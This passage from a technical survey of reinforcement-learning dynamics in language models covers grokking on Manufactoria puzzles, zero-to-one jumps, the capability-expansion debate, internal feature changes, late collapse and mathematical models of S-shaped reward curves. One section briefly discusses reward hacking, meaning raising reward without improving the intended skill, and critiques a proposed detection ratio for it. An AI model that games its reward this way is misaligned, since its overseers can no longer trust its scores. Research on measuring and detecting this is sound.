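A pass@k of zero only puts an upper limit on a model's success rate. A model that fails all 128 attempts at a problem could still have a success rate of about 2% on it.

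### A puzzle family that the starting model could not solve

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces DELTA, a set of programming tasks designed to test whether reinforcement learning can teach a model something it could not do before. The tasks cover puzzles from the game Manufactoria, bouncing-ball simulations, competitive programming, database queries and formal proofs. The training experiments use the first two.

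In Manufactoria, a browser game from 2010, robots carry strips of coloured tape through a factory. The player's program removes colours from the front of the tape, adds colours at the end, and sends each robot to be accepted or rejected. Sun and colleagues invented a programming syntax for the game and wrote new puzzles, so the model could not have seen the solutions in pretraining. In the HAS family of puzzles, the program must accept tapes that contain a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

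The starting model, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, had a pass@128 of 0% on this family. If that means 128 failures on each of the 100 test puzzles, its average success rate was probably below 0.023%. But each training step used 16 rollouts for each of 48 puzzles, or 768 in all, so even a rate of 0.023% would produce a success about every six steps.

Sun and colleagues compared three ways of training:

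- With a reward of 1 for a program that passed every test case and 0 otherwise, the model made no progress. Groups without a success are silent under GRPO.
- With a reward equal to the share of test cases passed, the reward rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off. Fewer than one program in 10,000 passed every case.
- With the partial reward as a warm-up, followed by the all-or-nothing reward, the model eventually solved the whole family.

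Training with partial credit probably stalled because a wrong program can earn much of the credit. For instance, a program that accepts every tape passes all the cases in which acceptance is correct. But the warm-up produced enough complete solutions for the stricter reward to reinforce.

After the switch, the share of complete solutions stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose sharply and settled at nearly 100%. Sun and colleagues call this jump "grokking", a term researchers first used for small networks that memorise their training examples and only much later begin to generalise.

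The model could have learned a lot during the flat stretch. At a success rate of 0.01%, the 768 rollouts in each step produce a success about once every 13 steps. At 0.1%, they produce one in most steps, and at 1%, about seven of the 48 groups contain a success. This hundredfold improvement would be almost invisible on a plot that runs from 0 to 100%. A simple learning rule can produce the same S-shaped curve without any change of mechanism, and an all-or-nothing score can make gradual gains look sudden. The experiment does establish that the change was large at any plotting scale, from no success in 128 attempts to near-certain success.

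The jump may also be sudden partly because the puzzles are similar. Every HAS puzzle asks for a pattern detector, so a method that works for one pattern should work for the others, and hundreds of puzzles can become solvable together. In a mixed collection, different problems would jump at different steps, and their average would rise smoothly. For a related reason, Sun and colleagues argue that researchers should track the hardest problems separately, because easier ones obscure them in an average.

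Two changes made the jump come earlier. The first put up to three past successful answers back into the group when a puzzle came up again, but the climb after the jump was slower than in ordinary training. The second added the failed test cases to the model's context and let it try again, which made training somewhat less stable. The jump came earlier when successes were more plentiful, which suggests that the flat stretch was mostly a wait for useful rewards rather than a fixed period of maturation.

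The choice of earlier tasks also affected whether the model learned HAS. Sun and colleagues trained the model on three basic families, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty, and finally on HAS. The model mastered HAS after training on REGEX, which also involves matching patterns, but stalled at a low score after COMPR, which treats the tape as a binary number. On a harder family, PREPEND, even the warm-up failed, and the share of complete solutions stayed at zero.

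A long flat stretch followed by a jump appeared in three more runs. The same Qwen model showed it on REGEX and on the bouncing-ball simulations, and Nemotron-14B, a larger model from a different family, showed it on HAS. The bouncing-ball run needed no warm-up, because the starting model could already solve some of the basic problems. The model's success rate jumped to about 70% near step 200. These runs make it unlikely that the jump is specific to one model or one kind of puzzle. They provide less evidence about its timing, because the published settings list a single seed.

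The bouncing-ball model also generalised beyond its training problems. It solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined two skills it had been trained on separately, compared with almost none before training. Its score was in the single digits on the hardest variants and stayed near zero on problems with perfectly periodic motion.

On REGEX, performance collapsed when training continued after the model had mastered the task. The drop is far too large to be due to chance. Sun and colleagues recommend stopping early or stabilising the training. They don't report how many REGEX puzzles the collapsed model could still solve with many attempts, so it's unknown whether the model had lost the method or only stopped using it.

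### The first success on a hard problem

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, looked at single problems instead of whole families. They set q_t(x) to 1 if at least one attempt at problem x succeeds at step t, and to 0 otherwise. The time to first positive is then

TTFP(x) = min{t : q_t(x) = 1},

and a zero-to-one jump occurs whenever q changes from 0 to 1 between neighbouring steps.

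Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, on the same 1,024 problems for ten steps. From the point where jumps were most frequent, they ran two continuations that differed only in the random sampling of answers, and tested each with 64 attempts per problem. The two continuations newly solved an average of 120 and 117.67 training problems. Zhu and colleagues call the continuation with more jumps the good one.

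In the same table, the "good" continuation also lost 116 problems it had previously solved, and the other lost 102.67. The net gains were therefore about 4 and 15 problems, respectively, which reverses the ranking on the training set. On three held-out sets, however, the continuation with more jumps had the better net result.

Chance alone can produce many of these jumps. A policy with a constant 1% success rate on a problem has a 47% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. Across two successive tests, the problem would appear newly solved about a quarter of the time and newly lost about a quarter of the time. The nearly equal numbers of gains and losses suggest that many of the problems had low, roughly constant success rates like this. Counting the successes on each problem, instead of recording only whether there was at least one, would better distinguish real changes from chance.

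Zhu and colleagues also looked for a sign that a problem was about to be solved. At each position in an answer, they calculated the entropy H of the model's next-token probabilities, which is low when the model is nearly certain and high when many tokens are plausible. The quantity exp(H) is roughly the number of plausible tokens. They divided the average of exp(H) over the first 20% of an answer by its average over the whole answer. An answer that averages 1.8 plausible tokens per position at the start and 1.2 overall scores 1.5.

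Failed answers tended to score higher on problems that the model would soon solve than on problems that stayed unsolved. A plausible reason is that the policy was still choosing between approaches at the start of those answers, and one of the alternatives worked. The signal is weak. In a test on coding problems, a similar ratio was higher for the soon-to-be-solved problem in about 61% of random pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers also had to change the window from the first fifth of the answer to the first half, which they chose because it separated the two groups most clearly in the same data.

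Their intervention, NAPO, uses this ratio to learn from groups in which every answer is wrong. It rescales the ratios within each such group to run from 0 to 1, then sets each answer's advantage to the negative of its rescaled ratio. This most strongly penalizes failures with the most early uncertainty, where the researchers expect a small update to redirect the policy most easily. Groups that contain a success receive the usual GRPO update.

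NAPO solved more held-out problems than GRPO in the first 50 steps, although the totals were similar later. A version that gave every failed answer the same small penalty had a pass@8 27 points lower than NAPO's on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition. The benefit therefore depended on which failures the training penalised. With a Llama model, NAPO raised pass@256 from 33.3% to 37.8% on AIME 2024 but lowered it from 20.0% to 13.3% on AIME 2025. These comparisons come from repeated tests of fixed checkpoints, so they don't show how much the results would vary with a new training seed.

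### Creating abilities or making rare ones common

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes its rare successes common. Yue and colleagues made the best-known argument against new abilities in 2025. As Sun and colleagues summarise it, trained models beat their starting models on a single attempt, but the starting models matched or overtook them when both were given many attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the starting model limits what training can achieve.

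Results from Zhu and colleagues show the pattern and how uneven it is. The table compares their starting model with the versions trained with GRPO and NAPO.

| Test | Pass@1, start | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@256, start | Pass@256, GRPO | Pass@256, NAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 | 28.5% | 73.5% | 100.0% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 8.6% | 28.3% | 73.3% | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 3.1% | 13.5% | 40.0% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
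| Math-Beyond | 4.3% | 13.4% | 39.8% | 33.7% | 35.9% |

GRPO raised pass@1 on every test and lowered pass@256 on three of the four. But the AIME sets have 30 problems each and the AMC set has 40, so the drops on AMC 2023 and AIME 2024 are one problem each. The six-point drop on Math-Beyond, a benchmark designed to test whether training can go beyond the starting model, is stronger evidence of a decline.

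Verma concludes without reservation, from a run with Qwen3-14B, that reinforcement learning does not expand what a model can do. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 points and pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. The pass@64 scores match 20 and 19 solved problems out of 30, so this decline may also reflect a single problem. The result is consistent with a narrower policy, but it is weak evidence for such a general claim.

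Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, took 29 grade-school problems for which a small mathematics model's single most likely answer was wrong before training and right afterwards. Before training, the model could already solve all 29 within 64 attempts, and a single random attempt was correct 23.5% of the time. The problems were therefore well within its reach and were unlikely to reveal a new ability.

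ProRL, a 2025 method, was the first reply based on longer training. According to Sun and colleagues, it expanded what a model could solve on tasks where the starting model did badly, specifically puzzles with letters arranged in two dimensions. Sun and colleagues' own HAS result is cleaner because the puzzles were new and all of one kind.

*Ring-Zero* (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model directly from its pretrained state and tracked both pass@1 and pass@1024. Pass@1024 rose early and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising. The paper divides the run into a phase that expands the range of problems the model can solve and a phase that sharpens its performance. On this account, both sides of the dispute are right about different parts of training, and a comparison made late in the run would not show the expansion.

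Yet a rise in pass@1024 doesn't prove that training created a new capability. If the success rate on a problem grows from 0.01% to 0.1%, the chance of solving it within 1,024 attempts grows from 10% to 64%. *Ring-Zero* describes the new patterns as dormant in the pretrained model, so its "expansion" sounds much like the amplification of very rare successes. Larger samples could detect even rarer successes, but no finite number of failures can show that a success was impossible.

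Both sides largely agree that silent groups tend to keep standard training within the starting model's range. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes a curriculum, an ordered series of tasks, as the remedy. The partial rewards in the HAS experiment served the same purpose. The outcome therefore depends more on how training supplies the first successes than on whether it uses reinforcement learning.

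In October 2026, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) still described the question as debated, and the evidence is divided. On ordinary mathematics sets, most of the gain comes from solutions that the starting model could already find with many attempts. With partial rewards or well-chosen earlier tasks, training can also make a model reliable on problems that it had never solved in a large sample of attempts. This reliability is in practice a new ability for a user who gets one answer, or for a safety test that makes ten attempts.

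### Procedures first, then planning

Scores alone do not show what a model does differently as it improves. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) used the wording of the model's answers to identify when each phase of training occurred. They collected short phrases from successful solutions, grouped those with similar meanings, and kept the groups that occurred in the most solutions. Phrases in these groups, such as "let's try a different approach", counted as planning, and all other words, including calculations and formatting, counted as execution.

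One study of eight language and vision-language models describes two overlapping phases of training. At first, the model quickly becomes more certain of the words it uses to carry out steps, a sign that it is learning to calculate and format reliably. Later gains in accuracy come with more varied planning phrases and longer answers. The proposed reason for this order is that a single arithmetic error ruins an otherwise good solution, so better planning improves accuracy little until the calculations are reliable.

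Some models skip the first phase or pass through it quickly. They include the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B, two vision-language models, and a Llama model already trained on a stronger reasoning model's answers. In these models, the variety of planning phrases rose almost from the start. Wang and colleagues suggest that the stronger models already had the basic skills. If so, the phases depend on which skills a model still lacks, and the same training may not produce them in another model.

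The ordinary Llama-3.1-8B base model, by contrast, became more certain of its procedures but never broadened its planning, and its performance stagnated and then declined. Wang and colleagues suspect that early training on procedures narrowed its range of strategies too soon, but they did not test this, for example by preserving that range from the start.

They also warn against using average token entropy to judge whether a model is still exploring. Most tokens are execution tokens, so the average mainly reflects them. Suppose execution tokens make up 95% of an answer and their entropy falls from 0.5 to 0.2, while the entropy of the planning tokens rises from 1.0 to 1.5. The average drops from 0.525 to 0.265, although the model has become less predictable when it chooses a strategy. In several of the models, token entropy stayed flat or fell as accuracy and the variety of planning phrases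 increased.

Their preferred measure, semantic entropy, is the entropy of how often different planning phrases occur. It is low when a model uses one phrase nearly all the time and high when it uses many phrases with similar frequency. A model can be almost certain of each next word in its context and still use different strategies on different problems.

The list of phrases is the weak point. The method is supposed to extract phrases of three to five words, but the published list also contains single words such as "but", "so" and "now", which can introduce a new plan or just link two calculations. Removing a random 30% of the list left the curves much the same. This shows that the result doesn't depend on any small set of phrases, but not that the phrases measure planning.

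Wang and colleagues provide better support with an intervention that changed the GRPO advantage A of each planning token to A + 0.2|A|, so that +1 becomes +1.2 and −1 becomes −0.8. For the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 68.5% with ordinary GRPO to 73.1%. For the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 8.9% to 8.3%. Extra credit for planning tokens therefore helps some models, but the experiment doesn't test whether models have to learn procedures first.

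The models' mistakes do not fit this order neatly. GPT-4o sorted failed answers into planning errors and other errors, and planning errors fell more during training in every model examined. For the Qwen2.5-7B base model, other errors did not fall at all. Wang and colleagues conjecture that better procedures could not rescue answers with a bad plan. That may be right, but the first phase then shows up in the model's confidence without a matching drop in procedural mistakes.

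### What changes inside the network

Researchers can also look for phases in the network's internal activity. In an early example, McGrath and colleagues (2022) studied how AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing itself, acquired human chess concepts during training. In the more recent studies, researchers examine whether such internal changes coincide with changes in the score.

Du and colleagues examined a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters at 13 checkpoints over 600 training steps. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into a large set of features, many of which respond to something a person can recognise. They trained a single autoencoder on data from all 13 checkpoints, because separate ones would number their features differently.

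Only about ten features changed substantially, mostly in the last layers. Those that strengthened responded to things like line breaks, arithmetic signs and the start of a new step, while those that weakened responded more to the content of the problem. About 86% of the strengthening took place in the first 50 training steps. Du and colleagues describe the change as gradual, but they saved checkpoints 50 steps apart, so they could not have distinguished a gradual change from a sudden one in that interval.

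Formatting also explains most of the early rise in the score. Training rewarded only correct answers inside a special marker. The table shows the results of a strict test that also requires the marker, the results of a lenient test that accepts a correct answer in any format, and the share of answers with the marker.

| Model | Strict score | Lenient score | Answers with marker |
|---|---|---|---|
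| Start | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| After short training | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |
| Start, with added features | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |

The strict score more than tripled, while the lenient score rose by only 3.3 points, well within its margin of error. For the last row, the researchers added the strengthened features to the untrained model's activity and got almost the same effect as training. At twice that strength, the strict score fell to zero. The model had mostly learned to mark its answers, which a reader of the strict curve alone would mistake for a new skill.

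The run also plateaued, which Du and colleagues attribute to a decaying learning rate. With a constant rate for 2,000 steps, the lenient score rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. They present this as a continuation from the plateau, but the model in the starting row used the marker in only 10.8% of answers, much closer to the untrained model's rate than to the rate after short training. The percentages are consistent with a test of 120 problems, on which a gain of this size is less than two standard errors. Reasoning probably improved somewhat, but the evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence for the change in format.

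A different set of features did affect the arithmetic itself. Switching these features off in the trained model lowered the lenient score on grade-school problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, whereas switching off a comparable set of formatting features had almost no effect. Adding the arithmetic features to the untrained model produced only a small part of the gain from training. Interventions like these could help explain a dip in performance between checkpoints. If the features an earlier checkpoint relied on were still active in the later one, the model would be less likely to have lost the ability.

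*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) studied a much simpler agent, in which phases are easier to establish. A simulated mouse looks for cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In some episodes the cheese is in the top-left corner, and in the rest it can be anywhere. The grid has only 14,520 possible states, so the researchers could calculate the policy's exact regret, which is the gap between its expected reward and the best possible expected reward.

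In a typical run, the mouse first moves up or left at random, regardless of where the cheese is. It then heads for the corner by a direct route, passing through the cheese if it lies on the way. Finally, it goes straight to the cheese. A program assigns a checkpoint to a phase if the checkpoint's action probabilities are close enough to the description of that phase. The regret stays nearly level within each phase and drops quickly between phases.

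The theory behind the study predicts such steps from a trade-off between regret and complexity. For an idealised learner that has seen n episodes, the cost of a group of similar policies is approximately

F = nG + λ log n,

where G is the average regret and λ measures complexity from the shape of the regret function around the policy. The learner favours the lowest cost. A simple policy with a regret higher by δG wins at first, and a policy more complex by δλ replaces it when

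n / log n = δλ / δG.

With δλ = 100 and δG = 0.01, for example, the switch happens after about 117,000 episodes. The learner gains more from a complex policy that reduces regret as it gets more data.

In 25 training runs with different seeds, the average estimate of λ was 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. Late in the third phase, the estimate tended to fall somewhat while the policy hardly changed, so a network can reorganise internally even when its behaviour is stable. The formula applies to the idealised learner, and nobody knows exactly how it relates to training by gradient updates.

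The phases depended on the set-up. Across four settings of one parameter and three of another, with 14 or 15 seeds each, some combinations always skipped the middle phase and one skipped it only in some runs. When the cheese was always in the corner, the mouse never learned to look for it elsewhere. These results are the best evidence in this section that phases can be real changes of policy, and they also show that the sequence isn't a fixed feature of the learning method. However, the agent is a small image-processing network, and its regret fell in steps, with no dip in performance.

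### Collapse late in training

Krishnan and Evans (2025), in *RLNVR*, describe a run that got worse after a good start, though its task had no checkable answers. They trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model to write social media posts about news articles. They rewarded posts for resembling successful ones on Bluesky and deducted for faults such as repetition.

For the first 80 steps of a 347-step run, the model produced varied posts. Between steps 80 and 100, the posts became more alike. After about step 100, all eight posts for a prompt were the same, each giving the article's title followed by its link.

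The average reward would have been a poor warning sign. In a sample batch from the first phase, the eight rewards range from 0.21 to 0.48, with a mean of 0.364 and a standard deviation of 0.072. In one from the second phase, they range from 0.35 to 0.38, with a mean of 0.360 and a standard deviation of 0.013. Tracking the spread of rewards, or reading the posts, would have revealed the problem about 20 steps before the collapse was complete.

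The model probably came to give identical answers because the plain post avoided the deductions, so training made it steadily more probable until it replaced all other answers. After that, no group produced an update, so training could not move the model away from the post. Krishnan and Evans's later finding that heavy deductions pushed the model towards even safer text fits this explanation. They think the model learned to give identical answers because these produce no update, which made them "safe", but nothing in the training rewards the absence of an update.

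The loss was real for a user, because the sampling settings that had once produced eight different posts now produced eight copies of one. This change was not an artifact of scoring. It is less clear whether the model could still have written a good post with another prompt. In a separate example, 15 steps of a different kind of training made a bland model's post more specific again, which suggests that narrowed behaviour can sometimes be reversed quickly.

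In a run described by Du and colleagues, the model's answers to its training prompts shrank from 205 tokens to 9 because it had learned to give only the final answer inside its marker. The reward stayed high. On held-out problems, the same checkpoints still wrote solutions of normal length and the arithmetic features remained active, so the model could still work through new problems.

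## Mathematical models of slow starts, rapid gains and plateaus

Many learning curves start slowly, rise quickly and then flatten. A learner that adjusts one number by one rule can produce the same curve, so the shape alone is weak evidence that each phase involves a different kind of learning.

### One good response and one bad one

Suppose a policy has only two possible responses to a prompt, a good one that earns 1 and a bad one that earns 0. Its only parameter is the logit z, the logarithm of the odds of the good response, so its probability of success is

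p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The expected reward is simply p. Plain policy gradient moves z in proportion to the slope of the expected reward, and the slope of p with respect to z is p(1 − p). With a learning rate η,

dz/dt = ηp(1 − p).

Multiplying by the same slope again gives the rate at which p itself changes:

dp/dt = ηp²(1 − p)².

The slope p(1 − p) is squared because a policy that almost always fails has few successes to learn from, and a given change in its logit barely changes its probability of success. The product p²(1 − p)² is 0.0625 at p = 0.5 and 0.000098 at p = 0.01, so learning is about 640 times faster at a success rate of 50% than at 1%.

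The solution of this equation gives the time between any two success rates:

ηt = 1/(1 − p) − 1/p + 2 log(p/(1 − p)) + constant.

With time measured in units of 1/η, the policy takes 95 units to go from 1% to 10%, 27 to go from 10% to 90%, and another 95 to reach 99%. It spends 44% of the time on the first nine percentage points, 12% on the next 80 and 44% on the last nine. Throughout, the policy only becomes more likely to give a response it could already give, even though the curve looks like a slow start, a breakthrough and a plateau.

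The length of the slow start depends mainly on the initial success rate. A policy that starts at 0.1% takes about nine times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 1%.

GRPO reduces the difference in learning speed between low and intermediate success rates because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is small when successes are rare. With very large groups, learning is about 127 times faster at a 50% success rate than at 1%. With groups of eight, the ratio is about 450, because at a 1% success rate all eight attempts fail in 92% of groups, and those groups provide no learning signal.

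### S-curves fitted to training runs

In *Predictive Scaling Laws for Efficient GRPO Training of Large Reasoning Models*, Nimmaturi, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) trained four language models on mathematics problems and found S-shaped reward curves. The models were compressed versions of two Llama models (3 and 8 billion parameters) and two Qwen models (3 and 7 billion). In all four, the reward rose slowly over the first 10% of training, quickly over the next 10%, and very little after that.

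These boundaries are fractions of a run, so they depend on when the researchers stopped training. If the run had been twice as long at the same learning rate, the boundaries would have fallen at 5% and 10%.

They fitted one formula to all four models:

R(t) = α r_init + βs + γ / (1 + exp(−δ(t − t₀))),

where t is the fraction of training completed, r_init the initial reward and s the model's size in billions of parameters. The last term is the S-curve, with height γ = 0.401, steepness δ = 39.9 and midpoint t₀ = 0.1. With these values, the middle 80% of the rise takes place between 4.5% and 15.5% of training, which does not match the stated phases. The text also puts the inflection point, where the curve is steepest, at 0.2 instead of 0.1.

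The size term causes a bigger problem. With β = 2.5, it adds 20 points for the 8-billion-parameter model from the first step, and training then adds only 0.4. The formula as printed can therefore give roughly the right plateau for this model, 20.8, but it can't describe a rise to that level during training.

The fit also does not explain the slow start. Nimmaturi and colleagues suggest that the model is first learning to interpret the reward signal, but did not test this. Their formula contains neither the learning rate nor the initial success rate on the problems, so it can't predict what would shorten the first phase. A second formula in the same paper, in which the remaining gap is proportional to the training step raised to the power −0.3, has no slow start.

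They recommend stopping at 20% or 30% of training to save computation. That may work when the curve has already risen and flattened by then. On tasks with a long flat stretch before a jump, like the Manufactoria puzzles, this cutoff could end training just before the model succeeds.

### Training as a damped oscillator

Ghosh and colleagues, an overlapping team, tried to derive the S-curve from the settings of the training run. They assume that the expected reward p is enough to describe the whole policy, and that training pulls it towards a stable level p*. With e = p − p*, their equation is

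M d²e/dt² + C de/dt + Ke = √(D/G) ξ(t).

The same equation describes a weight on a spring moving through a thick fluid. M is the mass of the weight, C is the damping from the fluid, and K is the stiffness of the spring. The right-hand side is random noise, which gets weaker as G, the number of rollouts per prompt, increases.

The mass and damping depend on the learning rate η, the momentum μ and the delay τ:

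M = (1 + μ + Kητ²) / (2η),

C = (1 − μ − Kητ) / η.

Momentum, μ, is the share of the previous update that the optimiser, the program that changes the parameters, adds to the current one. With μ = 0.9, updates take several steps to reach full size and continue for a while after the gradient has vanished, much as a heavy object keeps moving after the force on it stops. The delay τ is the number of steps between refreshes of the policy copy that produces the rollouts. If that copy is old, each update corrects an earlier version of the policy, which adds mass and removes damping.

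The stiffness K measures how strongly training pulls the reward towards p*, and it depends partly on the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Ghosh and colleagues can't calculate K from the settings, so they estimate it from the early slope of a curve.

If the damping is just strong enough to prevent overshooting, and the reward starts from R₀ with no initial speed, the equation gives their three-phase formula:

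R(t) = R∞ − (R∞ − R₀)(1 + ωt)e^(−ωt), with ω = √(K/M).

R∞ is the final level. The slope is zero at the start and greatest at t = 1/ω, when the reward has covered 26% of the distance to R∞. It has covered 80% by t = 3/ω and 96% by t = 5/ω.

Ghosh and colleagues fitted the formula to their three models, with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, using groups of 4 and 16 rollouts. They ran two seeds per setting and averaged them before fitting. For training reward, the formula accounted for at least 91% of the variation in each curve (R² ≥ 0.91).

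The fit describes the curves well but is weak evidence for the mechanism. The researchers chose R₀, R∞ and ω to match each curve instead of calculating ω from the momentum and learning rate. They also did not compare the fit with other S-curves, such as the logistic curve or the two-response curve above.

The fit also contradicts the theory. Ghosh and colleagues place their runs deep in the overdamped regime, where damping is so strong that inertia stops mattering almost immediately. The reward should then follow a simple exponential curve, which is steepest at the start. But the formula they fitted assumes much weaker damping. If the runs were overdamped, momentum can't have caused a substantial slow start.

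The theory also implies that group size affects the noise but not the average curve. The fitted plateaus, which were similar for both group sizes, support this, but the results on GSM-Plus, a set of altered grade-school problems, do not. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved 40.3% of these problems in one attempt after training with groups of 4, but only 30.8% after training with groups of 16. The standard deviation between seeds was below one percentage point in both settings.

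### When training and held-out curves part

Ghosh and colleagues used the fitted curves to check whether held-out reward kept pace with training reward. They first converted each to a fraction of its own total rise:

u = (R − R₀) / (R∞ − R₀).

Suppose training reward has risen from 0.2 to 0.5 and will eventually reach 0.8, so u = 0.5. If held-out reward has risen from 0.2 to 0.32 and will eventually reach 0.6, its u is 0.3, so it is lagging behind training reward.

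Their other check compares how fast training and held-out reward are currently approaching their plateaus. Near a plateau, the distance R∞ − R shrinks at an approximately constant proportional rate, so −log(R∞ − R) rises in a straight line. They measured the slope of this line over a moving window and divided the held-out slope by the training slope. A ratio of 1 means both rewards are approaching their plateaus at the same rate, and a ratio near 0 means held-out reward has almost stopped improving. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model with groups of 16, the ratio stayed near 1 over the middle 80% of training. The lag in the other two models with groups of 4 shows up as a ratio below 1, apart from late spikes when the training slope was nearly zero.

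They call a low ratio a sign of reward hacking, which means raising the reward in ways that don't improve the intended skill. But the reward here only checked the final answer, and a model that generalised slowly would produce the same pattern. The warnings also came from the smaller group size, where the held-out fits were poor (R² of about 0.55 to 0.69). An error in the fitted R∞ would distort both checks.

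Neither check detects a difference in level. If training reward levelled off at 0.8 and held-out reward at 0.3, both checks would still look healthy as long as the two rewards rose at the same pace. The formula also assumes that each curve approaches its plateau from below, so it doesn't fit over-optimisation, where held-out quality peaks and then falls. In that case the original scores are more informative than the normalised ones.

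### Oscillation in a bandit

The oscillator equation can also produce a non-monotonic curve. Its behaviour depends on the damping ratio

ζ = C / (2√(KM)).

If ζ is below 1, the reward overshoots its final level and swings back and forth with decreasing size. If the damping C becomes negative, the swings grow instead. This happens when

Kητ > 1 − μ.

A high learning rate, high momentum and old rollouts all make instability more likely.

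Ghosh and colleagues have shown these oscillations only in a simulated bandit, a problem with a single decision. The bandit had one prompt, eight possible responses with fixed rewards, and no sampling noise. With K = 0.12, η = 0.3 and μ = 0.8, the predicted threshold is a delay of 5.6 steps. As they increased the delay, the reward curve changed from a smooth rise to an overshoot and then to repeated swings. The change occurred close to the predicted threshold in the region where they expected their approximation to work best.

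The formula was less accurate at predicting when overshooting begins. With these settings, ζ is 0.56 even with no delay, so the formula implies an overshoot at every delay, but the simulated reward rose smoothly when the delay was short. The equation also implies that an unstable reward grows without limit, which is impossible when all the rewards are fixed, but the simulated reward kept oscillating within bounds.

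None of their language-model runs showed signs of this instability, so nothing yet supports attributing a dip in a language model's curve to it. Even if a run did oscillate, a reward that starts from rest would have to rise past its final level before falling. This mathematical model therefore can't explain a stall partway up, such as the one in the buyer's reward.

### Low initial success or momentum

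Learning starts slowly in the two-response model because successes are too rare at first, and in the oscillator because the optimiser needs time to build up speed.

The oscillator's inertial time, M/C, shows how long that build-up takes. With fresh rollouts, τ = 0 and

M/C = (1 + μ) / (2(1 − μ)).

For a momentum of 0.9, this is 1.9/0.2 = 9.5 steps. With just enough damping to prevent overshooting, the reward rises fastest at twice this time, or step 19.

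The slow starts in the puzzle experiments were much longer, at about 450 steps for Manufactoria and 200 for the bouncing-ball problems. Old rollouts could lengthen the inertial time, but the delay would reach hundreds of steps only if training were close to instability. Neither study allows a direct comparison, because Ghosh and colleagues don't give the length of their slow starts in steps and Nimmaturi and colleagues give only fractions of training.

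Momentum may matter even less in practice. Adam, a widely used optimiser, and its variant AdamW enlarge their first steps to compensate for momentum that has not yet built up. This should remove much of the initial lag.

*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory and an experiment that favour low initial success. In its mathematical model, a simple learner makes T yes-or-no decisions in a row and gets a reward only if all of them are right. If each is right with probability P, the chance of a reward is P^T. With 12 decisions, a learner that guesses is rewarded once in 4,096 attempts, while one with P = 0.9 is rewarded in 28% of attempts. Rewards are therefore very rare at first and become common as the learner improves.

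Supervised training on individual decisions shortens the slow start in this model because it raises P before reinforcement learning begins. The researchers found a similar effect in the language model OLMo-2 1B across three seeds. Its reward stayed near zero at first without supervised training on grade-school problems, but rose sooner with it. Momentum alone can't easily explain this difference, though supervised training may also have changed other things, such as how OLMo-2 formatted its answers.

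Results from Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, are also evidence against momentum causing a long delay. They trained 11 models from four families, and on average 76% of the total gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 update steps. They had matched the difficulty of the problems to each model family and discarded prompts whose rollouts all succeeded or all failed, so the models had enough useful rewards from the beginning to improve quickly.

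Low initial success therefore better explains slow starts of hundreds of steps, though momentum could add a short lag. Researchers could test this by training the same model with momentum of 0.5, which would reduce the inertial time to 1.5 steps, and separately by training it on easier problems.

### Why a curve flattens

A policy can stop improving because it has reached the highest level that the task and training settings allow. The most obvious ceiling is a success rate of 100%, but a penalty for moving away from the reference model can set a lower one. In the two-response case, if β is the weight of a KL penalty and p₀ the initial success rate, the best trade-off between reward and penalty is

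p* / (1 − p*) = e^(1/β) × p₀ / (1 − p₀).

With p₀ = 1%, the success rate levels off at 60% when β = 0.2 and at 22% when β = 0.3. Such a plateau does not show how well the policy could perform with a weaker penalty.

Training can also stall below the ceiling because too many groups have equal rewards. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) considered this as one explanation for an early plateau in *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?* They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict which position a user of Hacker News, a technology forum, would take in a new discussion, given the user's earlier comments and a list of possible positions. The model earned 1 for the right position, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for an invalid answer.

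Across three seeds, average accuracy on 283 held-out cases was 21.4% at the start, 25.0% at step 150 and 25.4% at step 300. The learning rate was constant, so learning-rate decay can't explain the plateau. The share of groups with any difference in reward fell from 44.0% in the first 50 steps to 40.3% in the last 50.

Equal rewards probably slowed the whole run, but the small decline in useful groups is unlikely to explain why progress nearly stopped. Each update used eight prompts, so the average number of useful groups fell only from 3.5 to 3.2, while the gain in accuracy fell from 3.6 points in the first half to 0.4 in the second. Zhao and colleagues say only that the scarcity of reward differences and the plateau occurred together.

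A ceiling in the task is at least as plausible, because a person's earlier comments may not reveal enough about their next opinion. On a separate test set, the trained model reached 27.8%, compared with 27.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 24.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro without this training. The plateau itself is also uncertain. The standard error of an accuracy near 25% on 283 cases is about 2.6 points for one seed, so a small continuing gain would be hard to detect.

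The large share of equal-reward groups also suggests a third cause, a lack of exploration. If the model had a 25% chance of success on every case, only about 10% of groups of eight would have equal rewards. The actual share was 56% to 60%. For many users, the model must have chosen the same position almost every time or moved between positions that were all wrong.

### Entropy and exploration

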